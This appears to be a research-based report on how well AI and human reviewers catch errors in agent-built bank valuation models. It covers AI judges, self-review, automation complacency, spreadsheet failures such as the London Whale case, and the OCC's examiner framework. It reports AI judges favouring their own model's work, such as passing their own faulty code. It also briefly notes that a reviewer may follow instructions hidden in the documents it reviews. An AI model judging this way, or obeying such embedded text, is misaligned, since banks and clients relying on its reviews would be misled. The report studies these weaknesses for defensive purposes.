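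| Discount rate | 1% growth, year-end cash | 1% growth, mid-year cash | 2% growth, year-end cash | 2% growth, mid-year cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 102.9 | 108.5 | 126.7 | 133.2 |
| 9% | 85.0 | 90.5 | 102.9 | 109.1 |
| 10% | 71.1 | 76.5 | 85.0 | 91.1 |

Six of the twelve values exceed $95m. The discount rate matters most, since the purchase looks good in every case at 8% and in none at 10%. At 9%, the answer depends on growth. The timing of cash never changes the answer, so the buyer can focus further research on the discount rate and growth.

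The 50% share depends on which options are on the list, so it is not the chance that the purchase is a good one. Adding a discount rate of 11% to the list would lower the share to six out of sixteen without any new information about the firm.

### How published research fared

Gao and Xiao tested the method on ten finance, economics and information systems studies from a leading management journal. The agents reproduced all ten main results and then ran 1,755 alternative specifications. Gao and Xiao counted a conclusion as surviving a specification if the effect had the published direction and was statistically significant at the 5% level. In two studies, the conclusion survived none of the alternative specifications. The highest survival rate was 78%, for one of the two outcomes in another study. Effects that lost significance usually kept the published direction. The median cost was $56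 per study.

The published text often contained little or no discussion of the choices that mattered most. Five of the ten studies also included a specific assurance about the analysis that their own data did not support. For example, one reported similar results without a certain group, but the effect fell to about zero when the agents removed that group.

A conclusion can hold in a high share of specifications and still be misleading, so the method needs other tests too. In one study, the conclusion held in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it. The method used in those 90 was probably picking up an existing difference between the groups.

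The result also depends on which AI model makes the list. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated all ten assessments and reached the same overall verdict on six. Three of the other four differed because it chose a different test of significance. In the fourth, it never proposed a correction for an existing trend, and the conclusion held in 46% of its specifications, compared with 10% in the original assessment. Leaving out this important option made the conclusion look more robust, so Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several AI models. They also warn that ten studies, only some of them chosen at random, cannot show how robust published research is in general.

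*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, also by Gao and Xiao, covers 324 papers that each use one of 13 natural experiments. These are events, such as a rule change, that affect some firms and not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. The agents ran 62,409 specifications. On average, 68% kept the published direction, but only 25% also remained significant, even at a looser 10% level. In 16% of the papers that reported a definite effect, a single choice decided the result. The most influential choice was usually how to define the outcome, which also divided the 150 agents on trading volume. Authors did not mention 42% of the choices that most threatened their conclusions.

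The three-quarters of findings that did not survive are not necessarily false, because a true effect can lose significance when a method adds noise. The agents had to rebuild the data for most papers, and they reproduced only 42% of the main results. Where they found the original data or code, they reproduced 15 of 18. Some of the apparent fragility may therefore come from the rebuilt data. Gao and Xiao add that they ran the process once per paper, and that the AI models had probably seen most of the papers in training.

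Their results also suggest that changing one assumption at a time, as many finance teams do, makes a conclusion look more secure than it is. Among the results the agents could reproduce, the conclusion held under the stricter tests in 81% of cases with the original specification, 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more changed. The valuation above is similar. Starting from a 9% discount rate, 2% growth and year-end cash, no single change takes the equity below $85m, but a 10% rate and 1% growth together reduce it to $71.1m.

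## Can one AI system check another's model?

An AI reviewer can find many mechanical faults in an agent-built financial model quickly and cheaply, but it also misses real faults and rejects sound work. Most of the evidence comes from computer code, short questions and workbooks with an answer key, so it gives little idea of how often an AI reviewer would catch a wrong valuation in real work.

A bank can arrange AI review in four main ways:

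- The agent that built the workbook checks it again.
- A second agent reviews it, running either the same AI model or a different one.
- A panel of AI models judges it, and the bank combines their verdicts.
- One team of agents builds the model and another team of agents validates it.

### Self-review and a second agent

Asking the agent that built a model to recheck it is the simplest option, but the gains are small for what it costs. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares self-checking with independent review on two sets of agent tasks. The best self-checking method raised accuracy by 6.0 and 6.2 points, while the best independent review raised it by 9.5 and 6.6 points and cost less. Reviewers helped more when they examined the agent's changes than when they examined the record of its steps.

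A reviewer that finds many errors is of little use if it also rejects a lot of good work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review found a larger share of the errors than any other arrangement, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers and did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from a different model family found fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. Self-review made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the outside reviewer.

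A different AI model may still be a poor reviewer, though. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten AI models reviewed pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong. Seven, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all GPT models, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No model judged both programs correctly in more than 19% of the pairs.

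Suppose a reviewer rejects 65% of wrong workbooks and 50% of correct ones. That 15-point gap is as wide as any in the BOBA test. If 40 of 100 workbooks are wrong, the reviewer rejects 26 of those and 30 of the 60 correct ones. It approves the other 44, of which 14 are wrong. An approved workbook therefore still has a 32% chance of being wrong, down from 40% before review, and the bank has to re-examine 30 correct workbooks. A reviewer with access to the source documents might do better than the ones in this test, which had limited information.

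A second review may find more errors if a different AI model does it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the AI model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%, which still left over 40% undetected. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Some records of the same-model reviews are also of uncertain quality, and Song excluded one batch for that reason.

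A reviewer can be useful even when it runs the same AI model as the builder. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that, in a test of agents working under banking conduct rules, such a reviewer removed 33% of violations without measurably increasing wrongful refusals. The reviewer did not help with the rule on withdrawal periods, probably because it miscalculated dates in the same way as the agent.

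### How accurate was the AI grader on financial workbooks?

Poeltl and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to grade most of the quality criteria on MBABench-2.0. To test this grader, experts assessed 12 of the workbooks themselves, which gave 1,152 verdicts to compare. The grader was right 96.4% of the time. It raised a false alarm on 1.8% of the criteria that a workbook met, and missed 11.1% of the real violations. These counts fit the published rates:

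| | Grader reported a violation | Grader reported no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 192 | 24 | 216 |
| No violation | 17 | 919 | 936 |

Accuracy is high largely because most criteria had no violation to find. A grader that approved everything would have been right 81% of the time (936/1,152). The miss rate matters more to someone about to rely on a workbook. On average, each of the 12 workbooks had 18 violations, of which the grader missed two. If its misses were independent, it would find all 18 in about 12% of such workbooks ((8/9)¹⁸ ≈ 0.12).

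The researchers also tested the grader on faults they had planted, one per workbook. It missed only 3.4% of these, about a third of its miss rate for faults that agents had made naturally. A bank that tests an AI reviewer only on planted faults may therefore overestimate how well it catches natural ones.

The 96.4% also does not measure whether an AI system can recognise a wrong valuation, because a fixed rule, not the AI grader, checked the final figures against the correct answers. The experts who checked the grader had a finished solution beside them, and both they and the grader had a list of criteria to look for.

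A reviewer in an office usually has none of this help and would have to find the error in the faulty valuation without knowing the correct equity value.

A stronger grader would probably find more violations. When Claude Fable 5.1 regraded 303 workbooks, its scores were about two points lower on average. While choosing a grader, the experts had also noticed that stronger AI models reported more violations.

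### Panels of AI judges

Adding more AI judges does little to reduce missed faults, because AI models make many of the same errors. The nine judges that Kohli tested were equivalent to only about two independent judges. On one set of questions, the panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. On two others, the best member was more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% against 77.7% and 91.2% against 88.7%. Standard methods of giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

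The choice of judges can also change the result. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had AI models from four families compare pairs of answers. Changing the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that represented the families equally. Swapping the order of the answers had a larger effect, changing 55.4% of the verdicts. The models were small and older. A bank that asks an AI judge to choose between two valuations can easily guard against the order effect by showing them in both orders and ignoring any verdict that changes.

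### Do AI models favour work like their own?

Poeltl and colleagues also found no evidence in the regraded MBABench-2.0 workbooks that a grader favours agents running its own company's AI model. An agent running Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 11.28 points below one running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI's Sol did the grading, and 11.58 points below when Fable 5.1 did. If the graders had favoured their own company's models, the gap should have been smaller with Fable 5.1 as the grader.

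Studies outside finance have found that AI systems favor their own work, even when they judge it against yes-or-no criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass faulty code if it had written the code itself, although 97% of its verdicts on code were right overall. High overall accuracy can therefore hide errors concentrated in one system's work. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

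An AI judge may favour answers from related models as well as its own. Awuni and colleagues tested four model families and found that judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than other judges did. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges in a medical test ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did.

Some of this apparent favouritism comes from uncertainty. An AI model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) allowed for this by checking how often the judging model also picked another model's wrong answer to the same question. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and only about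 half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

Labels can also bias AI judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference when judges did not know who had produced the work. Labelling work as the judge's own raised its scores, and labelling it as someone else's lowered them, whether or not the label was true. A bank should therefore remove the agent's name from a workbook before an AI system reviews it. That may not be enough, because Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to prefer text they can easily predict, and text from their own model family is usually easier for them to predict.

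### A team of agents that validates another team's model

In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025), Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan of Discover Financial Services, a US card company, describe a system that divides work much as a bank does. One "crew" of agents built statistical risk models, and a second crew validated them. Separate agents in the second crew compared the documentation with a modelling guide, rebuilt the model, examined which inputs drove it and tested it on altered data. A judge agent assessed their work, and a person directed both crews.

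The crews worked on public datasets about card fraud, card approvals and loan defaults. The validation crew found that the loan model was right 93.4% of the time on ordinary data but only 79.1% of the time after an agent had shifted the inputs, which is a good reason to monitor such a model closely. The rebuilt loan model matched the original within 0.1 points. But the agent had reused the original settings, so the match shows only that someone can repeat the work, and any mistake in the design would be in both versions.

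In the loan example, the testing agent altered the data but did not run the model on it, and the person had to point this out.

The researchers should have been more suspicious of the card approval model. It scored about 99.9%, and they took its strong results on altered data as a sign that it had captured the patterns well. A score so close to perfect normally makes a validator ask whether the inputs contain the answer. The data preparation had included counting each applicant's good and bad debts, and those counts are very close to what the model was meant to predict.

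The study did not test whether the validation crew could catch a bad model. The researchers planted no faults and reported no detection rate. They checked the outputs themselves, and an AI system had written the modelling guide. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are far weaker than current AI models, so a version built on current ones might do much better.

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) points out another gap. Okpala and colleagues compared their modelling crew with public solutions and automated software, but they did not compare the validation crew with a fixed set of ordinary tests. Without that comparison, an agent can get credit for finding faults that a simple script would have caught.

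Ahmadi Achachlouei therefore proposes crediting an agent only with faults that the fixed tests miss. The demonstration uses six versions of a credit-scoring model with five faults in total, three of which the fixed tests report. A simple script that repeats the test results finds 60% of all the faults but neither of the two that the tests miss. In one of those two, the model predicted 20 defaults in a group of borrowers that had 45, although the developer's note describes the model's accuracy as acceptable. The method has not yet been tried on an AI agent.

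The same standard would be useful for workbooks. An AI reviewer that reports broken formulas and an unbalanced balance sheet adds little if the bank already runs software that finds them. In the faulty valuation, the reviewer would add something only if it reported that the $8m is cash flow after interest.

### Where AI review works well

An AI reviewer can read every formula in every version of a workbook at any hour, without the boredom that human reviewers face. Few banks could afford to have people review every draft so thoroughly.

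*When AI Analysts Disagree* provides the best example of useful AI review. In its assessments of ten published studies, reviewing agents checked the code against written definitions and the raw data. They reported five faults serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. Most were ordinary programming problems, but some would have produced plausible wrong numbers. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test. Another had built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, but its design let the real effect in. The reviewing agents caught both errors before the researchers reviewed the same work.

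AI peer review had much less effect on the same paper's 150 agents, probably because those reviewers commented on choices with several defensible answers, while the code reviewers had a written definition to check against. A bank can therefore give an AI reviewer a precise specification, such as "the cash flow must be before interest", instead of asking whether the valuation is good.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reviews of 72 student research projects. Agents reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. An agent agreed with a human audit on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found that both had made errors, so an AI reviewer can also catch a human reviewer's mistakes.

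Review is cheap to run, but people still have to set it up and deal with its findings. Ahmadi Achachlouei gives a formula for the hours of staff time that an AI reviewer must save on each validation to pay for itself:

Hours to save = (*C*/*N* + *c*)/*r*

Here *C* is the fixed cost, *N* the number of validations, *c* the running cost of each and *r* the cost of an hour of staff time. With a fixed cost of $100,000, a running cost of $100 per validation and staff time at $150 an hour, the reviewer has to save 34 hours per validation if there are 20 validations, or 14 hours per validation if there are 50. Time spent on false alarms counts against the saving.

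### Can an AI reviewer supply effective challenge?

An AI reviewer can supply some of the expertise and independence that effective challenge requires, but its standing depends entirely on the people who use it.

Current AI systems can apply accounting rules and valuation methods well enough to find many technical errors. They are less reliable at noticing that a financial model answers the wrong question or doesn't reflect how the business works. These are also the mistakes the strongest agents make when they build models. Reviewing can still be easier than building, because catching an error may only require reading one label correctly. To do that, an AI reviewer needs the original request and the source documents as well as the workbook.

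An AI reviewer earns no bonus when a deal closes, so it lacks one common reason human reviewers have to be lenient. It can still make the same errors as the AI agent that built the financial model, especially if both run on the same AI model. It may also accept the developer's claims too readily, or follow instructions hidden in the documents it reviews. Ahmadi Achachlouei therefore wants a reviewer to treat the developer's records as evidence and never as instructions.

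Who controls the reviewer matters as much as which AI model is used. If the deal team writes the review prompt, it can soften the questions or rerun the review until the workbook passes. The validation team should control the prompt and keep the result of every run.

A reviewer has **standing** if its objections lead to changes. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, self-review wrongly rejected correct work 18 times, and the agent under review returned the same answer after 15 of those rejections. Ignoring the reviewer did no harm in those cases, but a builder could ignore correct objections in the same way.

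A bank can give an AI reviewer some power by building its review into the process, as in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, where work could not continue while a serious finding remained open. But a manager can switch off such a block, and an AI system cannot take the matter to the board or answer to an examiner for approving a bad model.

Ahmadi Achachlouei would let an agent propose findings and further tests, but not waive a required test, decide how serious a finding is or approve a model. US banks have to set such limits themselves because the guidance on model risk excludes agents.

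## How well do people catch errors in models they did not build?

People who inspect a spreadsheet alone, cell by cell, find about 60% of its errors. They find most simple typing errors but far fewer omissions and errors of method, which are closer to the mistakes the strongest agents make. An agent's work may be even harder to review because it looks finished, is often right and is produced faster than anyone can read it.

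### Errors in spreadsheets that people already relied on

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines six sets of inspections covering 85 spreadsheets in use at organisations. Commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, which took several days per spreadsheet. The inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. Some errors were probably too small to matter. Organisations may also send their most worrying spreadsheets to auditors, which would make the error rate higher than among spreadsheets in general.

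A careful builder can still produce a wrong total because each figure depends on many others. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone and got an average of 3.9% of cells wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a chain of 25 cells is

1 − (1 − 0.039)²⁵ ≈ 63%

For 100 linked cells it is 98%.

### How many planted errors people find

Researchers measure error detection by planting known errors in a spreadsheet and counting how many of them reviewers find. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. The students inspected it alone, then again in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors, and groups found 83%.

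If the three members had each missed 37% of the errors independently, the groups should have found about 95% of them (1 − 0.37³). They fell short because some errors are hard for everyone to see, just as AI models tend to fail on the same questions. In discussion, the groups only pooled the errors their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had caught alone. A bank could therefore get most of the benefit by having three people review a workbook separately and combining their lists.

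Across nine error-detection experiments with over 1,000 participants, the average detection rate was 60%, but it varied widely with the type of error. In one experiment, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors, and fewer than 60% found even the simplest one. Half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, three had rates below 10%, and nobody found all 14. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that detection approaches 90% only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas.

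Proofreading shows a similar pattern. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), people catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that are not words, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that make another word, such as "love" for "live". The $8m in the faulty valuation is like the second kind because it is a genuine figure used in the wrong place.

Omissions are even harder to catch, and Panko notes that people are especially unlikely to notice one caused by misinterpreting the situation. A reviewer who misreads the request in the same way as the agent will think the workbook is complete.

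Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, describes a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which participants found 56% of the errors. Qualified accountants found slightly more errors than business students. Experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones, but they finished sooner.

Everyone in these experiments examined the whole spreadsheet, but in offices a colleague often just looks it over to see whether the figures seem reasonable. Panko found no evidence that this substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones. He recommends that a team inspect every formula, and that it start by inspecting the written requirements before anyone builds anything. For agents, that would mean reviewing the request, where many of their errors begin.

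The 60% could be too high or too low for a bank. Participants knew they were looking for errors, while a reviewer on a busy day may expect to find none. But many participants were students, and a banker who knows the company and has its accounts open might do better.

### Reviewing work done by an agent

No published experiment seems to have measured how many errors finance professionals catch in agent-built models. The closest evidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

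Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 attempts (39%). A passing check in this experiment is much like a check cell that shows green in a workbook. In 34 of the 43 attempts where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager learns little by asking "Are you sure?"

People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that people find more defects when they check for longer. But participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough on the one they fixed. People's ratings of how thoroughly they checked may be more informative than their ratings of how confident they are.

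More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Together with the slightly better results for accountants in 1993, these findings suggest that reviewers need knowledge of the subject more than knowledge of the tool.

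Detection varied by task, from 8% to 75%. The easiest defect to catch was in a billing task, where the agent had to treat approved, refunded and cancelled charges differently. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Detection then rose from 28% to 51%, perhaps because of the feedback or practice, but confidence hardly changed.

Asking the AI system to defend its work can also make a review worse. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study of management consultants who used a language model to recommend business decisions. When they tried to validate its output, it responded with persuasive arguments and large amounts of data they had not requested. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". Her claim is too strong for financial models, because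 a reviewer can open the company's forecast and read the label on the $8m without asking the agent.

### Why attention falls when the system is usually right

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it has worked well so far. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bankers have begun to worry about it. A related problem, automation bias, is relying too much on a system's output and discounting evidence against it. Complacent reviewers don't look for the label next to the $8m, while those with automation bias may see it and assume the agent had a reason.

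In the programming experiment, a single success may have been enough to make participants less alert to errors. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is based on only six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

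The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a financial model, that extra work could be tracing an input through four sheets of a workbook.

Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the others used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the answer. Bankers who must defend a valuation have more reason to check it, though a tight deadline can weaken that reason.

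Checking less is sensible if the system really is reliable. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a wrong workbook takes a reviewer 30 minutes on average to recognise and another 30 to fix, while an error that gets through costs 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes, later. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of workbooks with an error is above

30/(3,000 − 30) ≈ 1%

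Now suppose 40% of the agent's workbooks are wrong, which is close to the best agent's record on harder tasks. The best checking time is

30 × ln(0.40/0.0101) ≈ 110 minutes

A reviewer who believes that only 4% of workbooks are wrong will check each one for 41 minutes instead of 110, but will miss an error in 10% of workbooks instead of 1%. Once the later damage is included, the shorter check leads to a net loss of about 200 minutes per workbook on average. A manager who measures only review time will conclude that the trusting reviewer is more productive.

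These figures assume that a reviewer who looks long enough will find any error. The experiments with planted errors suggest otherwise, so the true losses may be larger. Lijo proves, without this assumption, that someone who trusts the system too much will check no longer than they should and will let through at least as many errors as they would with the right level of trust. This holds whatever the chance of finding an error in a given time.

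Complacency may also weaken reviewers over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them. Analysts learn why interest must stay out of a cash flow partly by building valuations and getting them wrong. If agents build all the valuations, future reviewers may never make that mistake and learn from it.

### More drafts, the same reviewers

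Agents speed up building models far more than they speed up reviewing them. FrontierFinance reports that a model took 18.3 hours to build by hand and about 100 minutes to grade. At that pace, ten analysts working 40 hours a week can build about 22 models, and one full-time reviewer can just keep up. If each analyst instead has an agent build four models a day, the same reviewer receives 200 a week.

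In both cases, 40% of the models are assumed to be wrong, to isolate the effect of volume. The 20% detection rate in the last row is only an illustration of what hurried review might achieve.

| | Built by hand | Built by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models per week | 22 | 200 |
| Review time for each | 109 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Wrong models | 9 | 80 |
| Wrong models approved, if the reviewer catches 60% | 4 | 32 |
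| Wrong models approved, if hurried review catches 20% | – | 64 |

Even if the reviewer worked just as well in 12 minutes, the number of wrong models approved would rise about ninefold. But *Thinking is Bad* reports that detection falls when inspection is rushed, and also when it goes on too long. Reviewing all 200 models properly would take about 333 hours a week, or more than eight full-time reviewers.

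Review time also limits how much an agent can speed up the whole job. At the same pace of review, even an agent that worked instantly could make the job at most 11 times faster. Lijo makes the same calculation for GPT-5 on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. OpenAI had announced that leading AI models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but reviewing each output limits the gain to 3.6 times.

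An agent that makes its work easier to check can save more time than one that works faster. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests agents on audit documents, reports that the agents were much faster than auditors, but concludes that their value also depends on how easily auditors can review their work. American Banker's *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI-generated 'workslop'* cites a Stanford study in which employees reported spending almost two hours on each piece of low-quality AI work they received.

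### The London Whale: a review that found the problem

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost over $6bn on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. Its Chief Investment Office had built positions so large that other traders called the trader responsible the London Whale. The office tracked its risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days.

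In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit four days in a row, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, which immediately appeared to halve the risk. This relieved the traders of pressure from the limit, though not from the market.

Kwak's *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the bank's own 2013 report on how the new model worked. A specialist in London had built a series of Excel spreadsheets that staff completed "by a process of copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another". One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 10 to 12, the correct result is 2/11, or 18%, and the faulty formula gives 2/22, or 9%. Halving every movement makes a portfolio look less volatile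 than it is, and Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the error lowered the VaR. It was one of several flaws, so it may explain only part of the drop.

Before the bank used the model, its Model Review Group called the manual process "error prone" and "not easily scalable", according to ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013). The bank approved the model anyway and never automated the calculations, the trade magazine CFO reports. Approval was the step that failed, because the bank let the office use the model with a known weakness.

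Testing failed too. A US Senate investigation, quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, found that the model contained untested components and that its developer also ran it. Working through one row of the faulty formula by hand could have revealed the error. Staff could also have compared the VaR with the result of another of the bank's risk models, which had indicated possible losses of $6.3bn. Staff and managers disregarded several such warnings.

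Some risk managers also did not feel independent enough to challenge the office, *CFO* reports, and its new chief risk officer was still "learning the role" while the traders built their positions. A correct VaR might not have prevented the loss, since the office was ignoring other limits as well. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) blamed the office's poor judgement and execution, and said scrutiny of the office had not kept pace with its activities.

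### Barclays and Lehman: nobody checked the final file

In September 2008, Barclays was buying part of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had just gone bankrupt. Barclays' lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb, had to send the bankruptcy court a list of the contracts Barclays would take over. They received the list as a spreadsheet at 7:48 p.m. on 18 September, according to IT World Canada. It had nearly 1,000 rows and over 24,000 cells, and the court needed it as a PDF before midnight.

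The ABA Journal reports that at about 11:30 p.m., a second-year lawyer asked a first-year lawyer to reformat a spreadsheet. It contained hidden rows for contracts that Barclays did not want, each marked with an "n". Finextra's *Excel error leaves Barclays with unwanted Lehman assets* explains that the hidden rows reappeared when the junior lawyer resized all the rows, but the "n" marks did not. At 11:37 p.m., the firm sent the court a PDF that wrongly included 179 contracts.

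The original spreadsheet was right, so reviewing it would not have caught the error. At the last step, nobody compared the PDF with the list Barclays had approved. Counting the contracts in each would have exposed the error in a minute or two. The sale closed on 22 September, and nobody noticed the extra contracts until 1 October. The firm then had to ask the court to correct the record (Above the Law, *The Case For Sleep*, 2008).

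The same check is useful when an agent turns a workbook into a presentation or memo, because a reviewer's approval of the workbook does not cover the figures on the slides.

### AI errors that reached clients and governments

In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a review of a system that penalises welfare recipients. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the false references after the government published the report. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI and kept the original recommendations. The following month, journalists reported false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

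In both cases the known errors were in the text, not in a financial model. Anyone can search for a cited paper and find that it does not exist. The use of the wrong cash flow in a valuation is harder to detect, because no similar search would reveal it and outsiders rarely see the workbook. The client may not learn that the price was wrong until years later, and may then attribute the error to changes in the market.

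No public case of a comparable error in an agent-built valuation or forecast seems to have emerged by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that such models are safe. JPMorgan's error became public because of a huge loss, and Barclays' because of a court filing. A firm that finds an error privately has little reason to announce it.

Surveys can capture some of these hidden cases, but only as suspicions. In September 2026, the software company Macabacus reported that 62% of finance professionals believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of that 62%, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed" (Randall, 2026, *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*). Those respondents were guessing, so the survey measures belief rather than how often errors happened. It also does not support the article's headline, because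 the respondents were individuals rather than firms, and some of the errors may have reached only internal decision-makers.

Macabacus sells productivity software to finance teams and surveyed its own users, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and its sample may not represent the whole industry. Some of the other answers are less speculative because they concern people's own work. In the survey, 85% said they spend at least half an hour checking AI-generated models and other content before it goes to a client. Among analysts and associates, 43% said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of the senior staff who review them. The survey did not distinguish wrong figures from badly worded slides, so it cannot be used to estimate how many faulty financial models got through.

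## What review should a generated model pass before it informs a decision?

The review a generated model needs depends on how much a wrong figure could cost and how hard the resulting decision would be to undo. No regulator has written a procedure on this basis for models that agents build. The nearest US document is a framework the OCC gave its bank examiners in November 2026, but it mainly covers the agents themselves. The tiered scheme below is therefore a proposal, which takes its main principle from the OCC and its details from evidence on how agents fail and what reviewers miss.

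### The OCC's framework for examiners

The framework came out on 4 November with the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything it previously called AI, including ordinary fraud detectors as well as agents. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework is a resource for examiners that creates no duties for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a bank makes a bad loan because of a wrong valuation, that is credit risk, whether a person or an AI built the valuation. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC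 Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that banks can still learn from the framework what examiners may ask about.

The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. The questions in the last column are examples for an agent that builds valuations and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What it covers | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | May it value private companies or only listed ones? |
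| Risk | The consequences if its output is unfit for purpose | How much could the bank lose on a deal? |
| Control | Ways to prevent wrong or unauthorised actions | Who has to approve a figure before staff use it? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Who answers for the valuations it builds? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures and keeps working | Can staff value a company without the agent? |
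| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did anyone last test it on tasks with known answers? |

#### Consequence and delegated authority

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests ranking a use by its potential consequences, how much authority the bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, more than by the AI's technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse the decision, how well it can explain the output and what other systems depend on it.

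A bank should rank a generated model's risk by the decision that depends on its figure, and the agent's authority to act should only ever raise that rank. An agent that builds valuations moves no money, so ranking it by authority alone would put it with the harmless drafting tool in the OCC's example. But if a buyer bids $95m because of the agent's workbook, a mistake can cost millions.

#### What the OCC adds on model risk

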